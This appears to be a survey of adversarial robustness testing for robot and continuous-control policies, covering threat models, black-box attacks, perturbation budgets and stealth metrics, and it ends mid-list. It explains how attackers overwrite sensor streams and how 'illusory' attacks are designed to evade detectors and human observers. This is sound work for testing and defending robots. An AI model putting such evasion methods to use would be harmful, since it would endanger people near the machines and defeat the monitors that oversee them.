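# Testing the robustness of embodied and continuous-control AI when the attacker has limited access

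## How embodied agents work and what robustness means for them

An embodied agent is a computer program that controls a body, such as a robot arm, a walking machine, a car, or a simulated version of one. It takes in sensor readings and puts out motor commands many times a second. In most current research the program is a trained neural network, and a small, well-chosen change to a neural network's input can make its output badly wrong. Robustness testing measures how much harm such changes can do. In a network that sorts photographs, the harm is a wrong label, but in one that controls a machine, an error can also affect how the machine moves. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how one misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, then an unsafe plan, and finally a dangerous movement.

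### The control loop

An embodied agent repeatedly receives an observation and picks an action. Each action changes the world, which affects what the agent observes next. This is called closed-loop control, and it lets the agent use new observations to correct its course. An open-loop controller instead follows a fixed plan without using sensor readings.

The usual mathematical description of the cycle is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state s. The agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a single number as its reward. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that still affects the future. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts a robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensors as part of the environment, because the agent cannot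 change them at will. Someone who miscalibrates a gyroscope or shoves the robot is therefore acting on the environment and leaves the agent's program unchanged.

Farama's *Walker2D*, part of a widely used set of simulated training environments, models a two-legged robot with a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, joined by six hinges. Every 0.008 seconds of simulated time, the agent receives 17 numbers, eight for the height of the torso and the angles of the body parts and nine for velocities. It then outputs six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each hinge. These actions are continuous because a torque can take any value in its range, unlike the discrete actions in a video game with a handful of buttons.

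At each step the walker earns 1 point for staying upright plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort (0.001 times the sum of the squared torques). The episode ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2.0, or leans more than 1 radian, about 57 degrees. Otherwise it runs for 1000 steps, or eight simulated seconds. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. A walker that stands still collects about 1000. One that walks at 3 metres per second collects close to 4000, but if it falls at step 200 it collects about 800, mainly because it misses the rewards from the remaining steps.

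Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted version of this sum, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give in its standard form:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away has less than 1%.

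The policy is the function that turns observations into actions. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error, adjusting the network until the return stops improving. Although the notation uses the full state s, the agent often observes only part of it. The walker's 17 numbers leave out how far it has travelled, and a single camera frame shows where a leg is but not how fast it is swinging. Wu and colleagues treat this partial view as normal for real machines.

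### Four kinds of agent

The walker is the simplest kind of agent, with a policy that takes in a short list of joint readings and other measurements of its own body (proprioception). Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied a policy of this kind for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*. The robot walks without seeing its surroundings, and its policy receives 48 numbers covering the commanded velocity, the direction of gravity, body velocity, and the positions, speeds and last targets of twelve joints.

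Policies that take camera images as input must extract the same facts from thousands of pixels. Some contain a world model, a learned component that predicts how the scene will develop and carries an internal state from one frame to the next.

Other policies are trained by imitation learning, in which a person operates the robot and the network learns to reproduce the recorded actions. This training does not need a reward, so whoever tests the policy has to supply a measure of success.

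Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are the newest kind of embodied agent. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes a VLA as a model trained on web images and text, then adapted to output robot actions. Its inputs are camera images, a written instruction and often joint readings. Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters and predict a chunk of future actions at once; NVIDIA's GR00T N1 predicts 16. While the robot carries out a chunk, control is briefly open-loop because the model doesn't adjust those actions to new observations.

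The four categories overlap. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) use cameras and learn mainly from demonstrations, but a policy that takes joint readings as input can also learn from demonstrations. The important differences for a robustness test are which inputs an attacker could tamper with and whether a reward exists to measure the result.

### Why a controller is a different target from a classifier

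An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. Each picture has a correct label, and an attack succeeds when it makes the classifier return a different one. A controller has no single correct action. For example, a walking agent can recover from a stumble with many different combinations of torques.

How far an attack moves an agent's actions from what they would otherwise have been is a poor guide to the damage it does. *CIVA* (2026) compares attacks on a simulated walker that works from images, where each attack could shift every pixel by up to 24 of its 255 brightness levels. The comparison method PA-AD changed the walker's actions the most, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of distance between probability distributions) of 1.35, and reduced its reward by 17.38%. The new attack in *CIVA* changed the actions less, with a divergence of 1.130, but reduced the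 reward by 26.07%.

A bound that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, proved helps to explain the mismatch. Let D be the largest change that any allowed disturbance can produce in the policy's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). Then

loss in expected return ≤ 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D,

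where R is the largest possible reward, in size, for a single step. The bound runs in one direction only. If no disturbance changes the actions much, the loss must be small. If some disturbance changes them a great deal, nothing follows. And "much" is strict here. With γ = 0.99 the factor in front of D comes to about 19,800 times R, while the discounted return can never be larger than 100 times R, so the bound is informative only when D is around 0.01 or below.

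The effect of an attack also depends heavily on its timing. A wrong torque that a robot can absorb with its feet planted may topple it in mid-stride. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, therefore trains an attacker to pick the critical moments and do its damage in as few steps as possible. Shi and colleagues trained an adversary, a second policy, to make a four-legged robot fall. On simulated stairs, the adversary first turned the robot towards the edge, which did no harm in itself, and then used the stairs to bring it down. On flat ground, it did not turn the robot first.

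Errors also accumulate in embodied agents, unlike in a classifier that processes each image independently. One false sensor reading leads to a slightly wrong torque, which leaves the body in a slightly wrong pose, and the next decision starts from there. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this compounding as the main difference from supervised learning. Errors can also carry over through an agent's memory. *ARB4WM* (2026) points out that falsifying every camera frame can corrupt both the immediate action and the internal state that the agent carries forward.

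Policies trained by imitation show most clearly how fast errors can grow. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that this can happen even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. For some of these systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in use that exceed its errors on the training data by a factor exponential in the length of the task. In their simulation of one such hard case, sending no commands or random ones eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system settled by itself while the policies' feedback reintroduced their own errors. Predicting actions in chunks helped, as did training data with enough spread. These errors arose without an attacker, in a system built to be difficult, but they suggest that a small disturbance from an attacker might be enough to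 cause large errors.

The loop can also help the robot. A good controller detects when the robot is tilting and corrects it, so a disturbance that looks alarming at one step is often gone a few steps later.

Defences designed for classifiers carried over badly to agents. The standard defence is to train on attacked examples, but Zhang and colleagues found that in most environments this either made training unstable or added little protection against strong attacks. In the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21, earlier work with a similar approach had raised the score under attack only from −21 to −5.

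### The worst case and the average case

Robustness, for an embodied agent, means its performance in the worst case over a stated set of disturbances. Zhang and colleagues give the version for false sensor readings. When the true state is s, the attacker shows the policy a false one, ν(s), which must come from a set B(s) of permitted readings. The policy acts on the false reading, and the world moves on from the true state. The worst-case value of a policy π is

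min over ν of the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with actions from π(a | ν(s)) and ν(s) in B(s).

For the walker, B(s) might contain every reading in which none of the 17 numbers is off by more than 0.1. That limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. The same idea applies to pushes or false commands, but with a different set.

A robustness claim has to state the set of disturbances the attacker may use, because the result can depend on it. Shi and colleagues attacked a walking controller that had served in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics contest held in real underground environments. They combined hostile steering commands with false readings of the robot's orientation. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the attack toppled the robot in simulation and destabilised the real one. With errors of up to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both settings. Measurements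 support the 3-degree limit, since the robot's own orientation estimate was at times wrong by almost that much on a flat indoor floor. Testing against an unlimited attacker would be useless because, as Shi and colleagues remark, pushing a 50-kilogram robot with 10,000 newtons reveals nothing about its controller.

Random noise answers another question, namely how the agent does on average when disturbances have no aim. The gap between the two can be very wide. Shi and colleagues tested their blind walking policy with pushes of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. They tried four standard random tests:

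- a constant push
- pushes that changed every two seconds
- maximum pushes in random directions
- a single impact of 0.2 seconds

None of them made the robot fall in 1000 trials. The learned adversary, in the same force range, made it fall every time.

The likely reason is that making the robot fall takes a sequence of pushes matched to its movements. Suppose a fall needed ten pushes, each in the right one of four directions. Random pushing would find that sequence about once in a million attempts, while an adversary that reacts to the robot's posture can build it one push at a time. People are not much better than chance. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each to push the robot and override some of its movement commands with joysticks. Three of them made it fall.

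A thousand random trials without a fall support the claim that fewer than about three in a thousand trials with similar pushes would end in one. This rate may be what matters for a warehouse robot that nobody is trying to harm. The worst case does not show how often the bad sequence of pushes would occur by accident.

The two measures can rank policies in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues built a three-state toy environment in which the policy that is best without an attacker earns no reward once an attacker swaps the states it observes. A policy that acts at random still earns some reward because it ignores its observations.

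Nobody can compute the true worst case for a realistic robot, because there are too many possible sequences to check. A test gives only the worst result its attacks found, and the true worst case may be worse. Several defences looked sound until researchers trained adversaries by reinforcement learning, and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) records that those defences were not robust enough against the stronger attacks. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) therefore evaluates its agents against a large population of adversarial configurations.

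### Why limited access matters

The most direct way to search for a worst case is to use the policy's internals to compute its gradients, which show how each output responds to a small change in each input. Zhang and colleagues tested their agents with such white-box attacks, but people outside the company that built a robot often lack the access to run them. Some models, such as OpenVLA and GR00T N1, are open. However, the main network of Google's Gemini Robotics runs in the cloud, and Kadam and Parsa found no published figure for its size. They also list three systems announced in 2026 with no published method: NVIDIA's GR00T N2 and the robot-control uses of Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

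An independent evaluator is then in much the same position as an attacker. Either may have an interface that accepts images and returns motor commands, or only recordings of the robot at work. What a test can find depends heavily on the type of access.

Keeping a model closed does not protect it, though. *BadWAM* (2026) attacks world-action models, robot policies that predict future camera frames along with their actions. One of its attacks uses only the action commands. It searches for a small change to the camera image that moves those commands as far as possible from the ones the clean image produces. It needs no record of the correct actions and no signal of whether the task succeeded. *CIVA*'s results suggest that this objective is crude, but the attack still cut one model's task success from 96.5% to 43.1%.

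## Stating what the attacker can see, change and query

Even the action-only attack on world-action models requires an attacker who can repeatedly run the model on candidate images and then feed it the one that worked best. Such conditions belong in a threat model, which is a written statement of what the attacker knows, wants, can change and can query. It belongs at the start of an evaluation, because a tester who writes it afterwards may describe a weaker attacker than the one whose attack succeeded.

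### A form with five fields

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked a simulated car that should drive in a circle and breaks a safety rule whenever it strays too far to one side. As a form, their threat model looks like this:

| Field | Options | Entry for the simulated car |
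|---|---|---|
| Channel | Observations, actions, physics, another agent, scene, instruction | Observations: every coordinate, at every step |
| Information held | Parameters, critic, actions, rewards, recordings, simulator | 20 recorded episodes of safe driving, with observations and actions; a matching simulator that returns task rewards |
| Interactions | Queries of the agent and steps in the environment, before and during the attack | No queries; 12,000 simulator steps without the agent under test |
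| Size of the change | Limit, units, share of steps attacked | At most 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 per coordinate, in raw units |
| Goal | Lower return, more safety violations, a chosen behaviour | More steps beyond the boundary |

The channel is where the attacker first interacts with the system. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by channel rather than by outcome, because most of them end in a bad movement. If someone puts up a sign telling robots to turn left, and a robot reads it correctly and obeys, the attack came through the scene, and sharper vision would not have stopped it. If a printed pattern makes the robot see an obstacle that isn't there, the attack came through the observations. One attack can use two channels, as when Shi and colleagues combined hostile steering commands with false orientation readings.

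A yes or no for each item describes the attacker's information better than a label does. The critic needs its own entry. Many policies are trained alongside a critic, a second network that estimates how much return will follow from a given situation. An attacker who has the critic can search directly for the observations that lead to the worst outcomes. A robot can run without its critic, so a company might publish only the policy.

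The interactions field needs separate counts of environment steps and queries to the agent. Fan and colleagues count any evaluation of the attacked policy as a query, whether the attacker is training or searching for a perturbation, but they don't count normal operation.

Queries made during the attack are the hardest kind of access to get. In *SEBA*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested SimBA, an attack borrowed from image classification, and found that it needed 400 queries for each action the agent took. The walker described earlier acts every 0.008 seconds, which would leave 20 microseconds per query. A robot in normal use also evaluates only one observation per step, so the attacker would need a second copy of the policy to query.

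The attacker's goal determines what a tester should measure. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024) attacked simulated robot arms trained to close a window and tried to make them open it. In another experiment, meant to represent someone tricking a car into speeding, they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run at a moderate pace and then attacked it to make it run faster. The attack raised the robot's return from 3027 to 4423, so a tester who looked only for lost return would have recorded it as an improvement.

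### Several attackers called "black-box"

In image classification, "black-box" has a fairly settled meaning. The attacker submits an image and gets back either a label or a score for every class (*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, 2026). An attack on a controller could also use rewards, a simulator or a record of past behaviour, and researchers disagree about which of these a black-box attacker may have.

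Papers use "black-box" for different levels of attacker access. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) reports that two attacks published under that label in 2017 assumed the attacker knew the structure of the agent's network and had its training environment. It proposes a stricter definition, which did not become standard, in which the attacker has neither and can only watch the agent at work before the attack. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a black-box attacker has no inside information about the policy but may interact freely with the unattacked environment, and builds a substitute policy. Liu and colleagues, writing about robots that run on large pretrained models, apply the term to anyone who can give the robot language input, move objects around it or query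 its outputs.

Three recent attacks show how much the meaning of limited access varies. Huang and colleagues' SEBA trains a generator of false images by running the agent and collecting rewards. In the Behavior Imitation Attack, Yamabe and colleagues train an adversary to make the agent copy a demonstrated behaviour. They define black-box access as seeing the policy's inputs and actions, and no-box access as seeing only the inputs. Fan and colleagues' attack works from recordings. The table compares these attacks with projected gradient descent, a white-box attack that uses the policy's gradients to find a harmful input.

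| Attack | What the attacker sees of the policy | Queries of the agent | Task environment | Recordings | Overwrites observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box gradient attack, as Huang and colleagues ran it | Parameters and gradients | 20 per step during the attack | Not needed beforehand | None | Every step |
| SEBA (Huang and colleagues) | Actions | 800,000 in training, none during the attack | 160,000 steps, with rewards | None | Every step |
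| Behavior Imitation Attack, black-box (Yamabe and colleagues) | Inputs and actions | Throughout training | Needed, without rewards | 20 episodes of the wanted behaviour | Every step |
| Behavior Imitation Attack, no-box (Yamabe and colleagues) | Inputs only | Throughout training | Needed, without rewards | 20 episodes, without actions | Every step |
| Demonstration-guided attack (Fan and colleagues) | Actions, in recordings only | None | 12,000 steps, with rewards | 20 episodes of normal, safe operation | Every step |

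SEBA made 800,000 queries over 160,000 real steps because each real step came with four more from a learned model of the environment, and all five needed an action from the agent. On a robot that makes 20 decisions a second, the real steps would take a little over two hours, not counting the time to set it upright after each fall, and the queries would take eleven hours. That much access is feasible for someone who has bought the robot but not for someone who passes it in a warehouse.

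A no-box attacker still queries the agent. It never sees an action, but it feeds the agent false observations throughout training and watches what happens next. In a simulated task where each action has a predictable effect, the next observation reveals most of what the action was. Yamabe and colleagues give this as the reason their no-box attack did almost as well as the black-box one. They report that either attack takes about six hours of training on one H100 GPU. The number of agent evaluations would be more useful for a threat model, because a faster computer shortens the training time without making the agent easier to access.

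Fan and colleagues' attacker makes no queries but needs recordings, meaning logs of sensor values and motor commands, and an environment that matches the task and returns its rewards. Filming a robot from a distance would not produce such logs, but they do not have to come from the robot under attack. Across 11 pairs of separately trained controllers, an attack built on another controller's logs caused a median of 1.03 times the safety cost of one built on the target's own logs. A public dataset of safe driving could therefore help someone attack a car whose data it does not include.

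How easily an attacker can get each kind of access depends on the robot, so these attackers can't be ranked from strong to weak. An attacker can easily query a robot on general sale for hours, but may find it hard to build a matching simulator. For a robot behind a factory fence, the reverse could be true. Liu and colleagues ask researchers to report the number of queries, the attacker's privileges and the effort of any physical set-up, which would let readers judge each case.

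### Reading and overwriting the sensor stream

In all three limited-access attacks, the attacker cannot see the policy's parameters but can read every observation and replace it before the agent acts. This gives the attacker a great deal of power, which the label "black-box" does not convey.

Most research on observation attacks assumes that the attacker sees the true state and changes only what the agent observes, so the attacker is better informed than the agent. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. Many policies take in the last few camera frames together, but Zhao and colleagues allow the attacker to alter only the newest one, since the older frames are already in the agent's memory.

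An attacker may be able to change observations without being able to read them. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) defines one attacker who can do both and another who can only change them. It compares the first to a man in the middle, who intercepts messages and passes on altered ones, and the second to someone who spoofs GPS or lidar and sets a false value without seeing the true one. Neither attacker has access to actions, rewards, queries or the training environment. Both could still do harm in the study's 22 cooperative game tasks, where it is enough to make teammates perceive the world differently. These results may not carry over to a single robot, which has no teammates to confuse, but the distinction between read and write access still applies. SEBA, the Behavior Imitation Attack and the demonstration-guided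 attack all compute each false observation from the true one, so none of them would work for a spoofer who cannot read observations. The paper covers what an attacker does with write access and explicitly leaves aside how anyone gets it.

Fan and colleagues' test on a real robot gives a fairly concrete example of when an attacker could have both. Their small wheeled robot drove around an indoor track while its onboard computer handled the sensors and a separate workstation ran the policy. The attack altered the measured speed and turning rate, along with 128 numbers that a neural network had compressed from the camera image. It is hard to see how anyone could produce such changes by holding something in front of the lens. Fan and colleagues instead assume that the attacker has already broken into the perception software, and they did not attempt camera spoofing.

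Such a break-in is possible because robots pass sensor readings between programs through middleware such as ROS, and a robot whose policy runs in the cloud sends its camera images over a network. Researchers have paid this route little attention. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, six involve middleware, networks or external services, while 29 involve perception.

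On Fan and colleagues' robot, the steering commands had to travel back from the workstation to the wheels. An intruder who controlled that connection could have replaced the commands directly, with no need to attack the observations. Overwriting the sensors makes sense mainly when the commands are harder to reach or when something checks them. This is plausible, since Liu and colleagues found that 46 of 61 defence records cover the interface where a model's output becomes an action, while only 20 cover perception. An attacker might also choose to overwrite the sensors so that the robot appears to have made its own mistake.

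Attackers outside the software have much less control. They can stick a patch on a wall or shine a light at a camera, but a patch can't change its pattern 20 times a second in response to the robot's camera input. Liu and colleagues list what such physical attacks must work despite: changes in viewing angle, distance and lighting, objects in the way, the robot's movement and automatic exposure.

Giving the attacker full read and write access is still useful to a tester, because it stress-tests the policy against any sensor error below a certain size. If a robot withstands a strong attack of this kind, a spoofer with the same budget and less information poses little threat to it. Testers should report that a robot that fails may still be safe from anyone who cannot get into its software.

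The form should also record the share of time steps attacked. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an attack fraction, the long-run share of time steps when the attacker is active. It is 1 for SEBA and the other two. Zhao and colleagues recount an early objection that constant interference is impractical and risks discovery. The researchers who raised it built a timed attack that reduced the agent's reward as much as constant interference did while attacking a quarter as often.

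### Choosing the size of the permitted change

Most papers give the perturbation budget ε as a single number, which means little without its units. Yamabe and colleagues set ε to 0.3 after standardising observations so that each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 over the agent's training. Fan and colleagues apply the limit to raw values, before any rescaling inside the policy, so their budgets have to vary with the task. They use up to 0.20 for the simulated car in the table above and at most 0.007 in MetaDrive, a driving simulator.

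The choice of units for ε affects how far the attacker can falsify each sensor. Suppose that the walker's torso height has a standard deviation of 0.05 metres and its forward speed has a standard deviation of 1 metre per second. With ε = 0.3 in standardised units, the attacker can falsify the height by up to 1.5 centimetres and the speed by up to 0.3 metres per second. With ε = 0.1 in raw units, the limits are 10 centimetres and 0.1 metres per second. The attacker can then report a height two standard deviations off, which may look like a fall, but can change the speed by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

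A separate limit for each coordinate avoids the problem. These limits are most defensible when they come from the measured error of each sensor, as with Shi and colleagues' 3-degree limit on orientation. Coordinates that the attacker cannot reach, such as joint encoder readings for an intruder on the camera link, should get a limit of zero. Both Yamabe and colleagues and Fan and colleagues let the attacker change everything at once, which is simpler but assumes the attacker has taken over every sensor.

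Two papers that both report a budget of 0.2 can have tested very different attackers if they apply the limit across coordinates differently. The usual rule, L∞, caps each coordinate separately, so all of them can reach the cap at once. The L2 rule caps the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. For the walker's 17 numbers, an L∞ budget of 0.2 permits a change of length 0.2 × √17, or about 0.82, roughly four times what an L2 budget of 0.2 permits. For an image of 84 by 84 pixels in three colours, which has 21,168 values, the ratio is about 145.

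For images, the usual unit is one brightness level out of 255. Huang and colleagues use 8/255, so each colour value in a pixel can change by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. Yamabe and colleagues use 3/255 in their image experiments, and *CIVA* tests up to 24/255. The convention comes from work on photographs, where it roughly guarantees that people won't notice the change. On the flat backgrounds of a simulated scene, 8 levels of speckle may be easier to see. The form should also record where in the processing the limit applies, because the 84-by-84 image that reaches the policy is usually a shrunken copy of the camera image.

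A pixel limit also rules out many things a real attacker might do. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* excludes from its threat model any semantic change exceeding ε, such as an altered scene that still looks natural. Liu and colleagues call pixel magnitude alone a poor proxy for embodied risk.

A test should cover several values of the budget ε, because no single value is right and the verdict on a defence can depend on which is chosen. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) tried randomised smoothing, which averages the agent's decisions over noisy copies of the observation. Smoothing improved performance under attack by an average of 61% at an L2 budget of 0.05, but by 15% at 0.2. Adversarial training improved it by 10% and 8% respectively. If the agent's developers knew the budget during training, as *Pessimistic-Behavior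 / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* assumes, the test should also include larger budgets.

### Small changes and undetectable changes

A change can stay within ε and still be easy to detect. For example, a real body could not move in a way that makes the walker's reported height jump up 10 centimetres and back down within two readings, 0.008 seconds apart. A monitor that predicts each observation from the previous observation and the action taken would detect the jump immediately.

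Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore define stealth by what the agent experiences over a whole episode. Let ρ be the probability distribution of the observations and actions in a normal episode, and ρ_ν the distribution under an attack ν. An ε-illusory attack lowers the agent's return as far as possible subject to

KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ ε,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The symbol ε is now a limit on detectability and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget. When the divergence is zero, the attack is perfectly illusory: no statistical test on the agent's observations and actions can do better than guessing.

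Their smallest example has one decision. The state is A with probability 1/3 or B with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state and picks one of two actions, with an expected reward of 1. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces that reward to 0, but the agent then sees A two-thirds of the time. After 20 such episodes, the observations would typically be about 100 times more likely under this attack than under no attack. The illusory attacker always lies in state A and lies half the time in state B. The agent then sees A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. Its expected reward is 1/6, so the attack does slightly less damage but can't be detected from the states the agent sees.

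In longer tasks, the perfect attack feeds the agent simulated observations. The attacker picks a false starting state and from then on computes what the agent would see if that state were real. The attacker uses symmetries in the task to ensure that these false starting states appear as often as they should. Each of the agent's actions has a believable effect on the simulated body, while the real body does something else.

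Franzmeyer and colleagues tested illusory attacks on four simulated control tasks, including a one-legged hopper and a running robot. They gave the agent a detector set to a 3% false-alarm rate. The detector caught nearly all conventional attacks but very few illusory ones. Ten people who watched short videos of the two simplest tasks also spotted the conventional attacks, but called the illusory ones suspicious about as often as normal footage. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. A better detector might also have caught more illusory attacks, because the researchers adjusted the permitted divergence in each task to the sensitivity of this particular detector.

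*Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026), a control-theory paper, notes that quantifying stealth requires first specifying a detection mechanism. Any claim on the form that an attack is "undetectable" should therefore name the detector, its false-alarm rate and the length of the record it examines. The form should also list what the attacker needs to remain undetected. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiments, the attacker knows how the environment responds to actions, can sample the agent's behaviour, follows the agent's full history of observations and actions, and has a large budget for changing what the agent sees.

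The word "illusory" has since taken on a looser meaning. The version in *CIVA* adds a penalty for each frame that differs visibly from a predicted clean frame. This keeps single images plausible but does not require the episode's statistics to match. The attack also uses the policy's gradients, so it is white-box.

### What Fréchet Inception Distance measures

Huang and colleagues measure the visibility of their attack by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a score that researchers devised to judge image generators. To compute it, one passes two sets of images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and records a list of features for each image. Each set then has an average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The score is

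FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is zero when the two sets have the same averages and covariances, and it grows as they drift apart.

SEBA's FID on the simulated robots was 62.43, against 109.43 for projected gradient descent with the same pixel limit of 8/255, so the pixel limit and the FID measure different things. The FID can also rise without much change in the damage. When Huang and colleagues removed the part of SEBA that makes its images look realistic, the FID rose to 97.18, while the return of a walking robot under attack stayed low. It was 22.64, compared with 35.74 for the full method and 944 without an attack.

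These figures support the claim that SEBA's images, as a set, resemble clean ones more than its rivals' images do. They do not show that any given frame looks unchanged, because the FID does not compare each false frame with the true frame it replaced. An attacker could show the agent the clean frames of an episode in random order and score exactly zero, although nearly every observation would be false. In a large set, one badly distorted frame also barely changes the averages, but a human supervisor may need to see only that frame to notice the attack. There is also no agreed score below which people stop noticing changes, and a network trained on photographs may not detect changes that people would notice in a rendered scene.

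To claim that single frames look unchanged, a tester has to compare each false frame with its own original. The tester can use LPIPS, an image distance that researchers fitted to human judgements of similarity, and should report the worst frame of an episode alongside the average. The order of the frames has to be checked separately, with a detector that follows the episode over time, because each frame in a shuffled sequence would still look normal.

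## Choosing tasks and test environments

The attack channel specified in a threat model rules out many test environments. An attack on written instructions needs a robot that takes them, and an attack on camera images needs a policy that uses a camera. Several environments usually remain, and each can reveal some kinds of damage but not others.

### What an environment must offer

The agent's clean return, which it earns without an attack, needs to be high enough for an attack to lower it noticeably. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested agents on a simulated moon landing using *RoAd-RL*, a software library of attacks and defences. In training, two agents had reached returns of 273 and 286, and a third only 123. They averaged each agent's attacked return over several perturbation budgets and divided it by the clean return, so a score of 1 means no damage. The third agent scored between 1.28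 and 1.47 under three gradient attacks. Mohan and colleagues do not count this as robustness, because the policy was so weak that small disturbances sometimes improved it.

The agent also has to use the channel under attack. On a highway task in the same study, one agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack, with or without any of six defences. Two of those defences cut another agent's score to less than a third. The first agent may have learned to drive the same way whatever it observed. A tester can check for this beforehand by feeding the agent blank observations or observations from another episode. If the return stays the same, attacks on that channel will probably fail too, but their failure won't be evidence that the agent is robust.

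If the attacker wants the agent to break rules, the environment has to count violations separately from reward. The tester needs both numbers because a speeding car may earn more reward, while a car that stands still breaks no rules but earns nothing.

Published agents make results easier to compare. Huang and colleagues trained the agents they attacked with SEBA, and Mohan and colleagues also trained their own. If another team reports more damage to its own agents, the cause may be a stronger attack or weaker agents.

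Episodes also have to take little compute. Mohan and colleagues ran 115,200 of them to test six agents, and their gradient attacks needed no training. A learned adversary needs many more episodes for training before the measurement starts.

### Walkers, arms and cars

The physics simulator MuJoCo runs the two-legged walker described earlier and other simple bodies, such as a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant. These tasks suit attacks on joint readings, motor commands and physics. Small networks can learn them well, so running thousands of episodes is practical. Their main weakness is that the return doesn't distinguish between kinds of damage. A walker that normally has a return of about 4000 drops to 2000 if it slows from 3 metres per second to 1, or if it falls halfway through the episode. Testers should therefore record falls separately.

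Researchers also train policies to control such bodies from camera images. Huang and colleagues attacked agents on five tasks of this kind. An attacker can change far more values in an image than in a list of joint readings. Running the same task with each type of input gives some idea of how much the input type matters, although the two policies are trained separately and may differ in other ways. The rendered scenes are bare, so these tasks reveal little about the effects of clutter or changing light.

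Meta-World has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Each task has a success test as well as a reward. Some tasks come in opposite pairs, like opening and closing a window, so when an attacker wants a particular wrong behaviour, the success test of the opposite task can detect it. Meta-World has no separate safety cost, so an arm that knocks against the table on its way to the goal still succeeds.

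*ARB4WM* attacks four agents that contain world models and work from images. It uses ten tasks from Meta-World and ten from the DeepMind Control Suite, both built on MuJoCo. The attacker has access to the agents' parameters and internal states, so a tester with limited access can reuse the tasks but needs other attacks.

Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive provide the missing safety costs. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, simple bodies such as a ball, a car or a drone earn reward for moving along a circle or down a corridor, and the environment separately counts the steps on which they cross a boundary or exceed a speed limit. Fan and colleagues attacked a simulated car with a task of this kind. MetaDrive assembles roads from standard pieces, adds traffic, and can count crashes and departures from the road as costs. By default, its policies receive simulated lidar distances and the car's state, so it tests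 attacks that falsify numerical inputs rather than attacks on a camera facing a real street.

### Robust-Gymnasium

Most of these environments have no built-in attacker, so each research team writes its own. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts more than sixty tasks from eleven sets under a common interface for disturbing them. The tasks include eleven from MuJoCo, nine with safety costs (Safety MuJoCo), twelve with robot arms and twelve that need several agents to cooperate. Others involve mazes, a kitchen, robot hands and a humanoid.

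The interface places "disruptors" at several points in the control loop. At each step, an observation disruptor turns the true state s into a false one, s̃ = Dₛ(s). The policy picks an action a from π(a | s̃), and an action disruptor changes it to ã = Dₐ(a). The environment then samples the next state s′ from P(s′ | s, ã), using the true state s. An environment disruptor may have altered P. The observation disruptor can also falsify the reward, but this matters only while the agent is learning, because a fixed policy does not take the reward as an input.

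Disturbances come in four modes:

- Random disturbance adds noise, for example from a normal or uniform distribution.
- Adversarial disturbance lets an opponent choose the change.
- Internal dynamic shift alters the robot itself, such as lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5.
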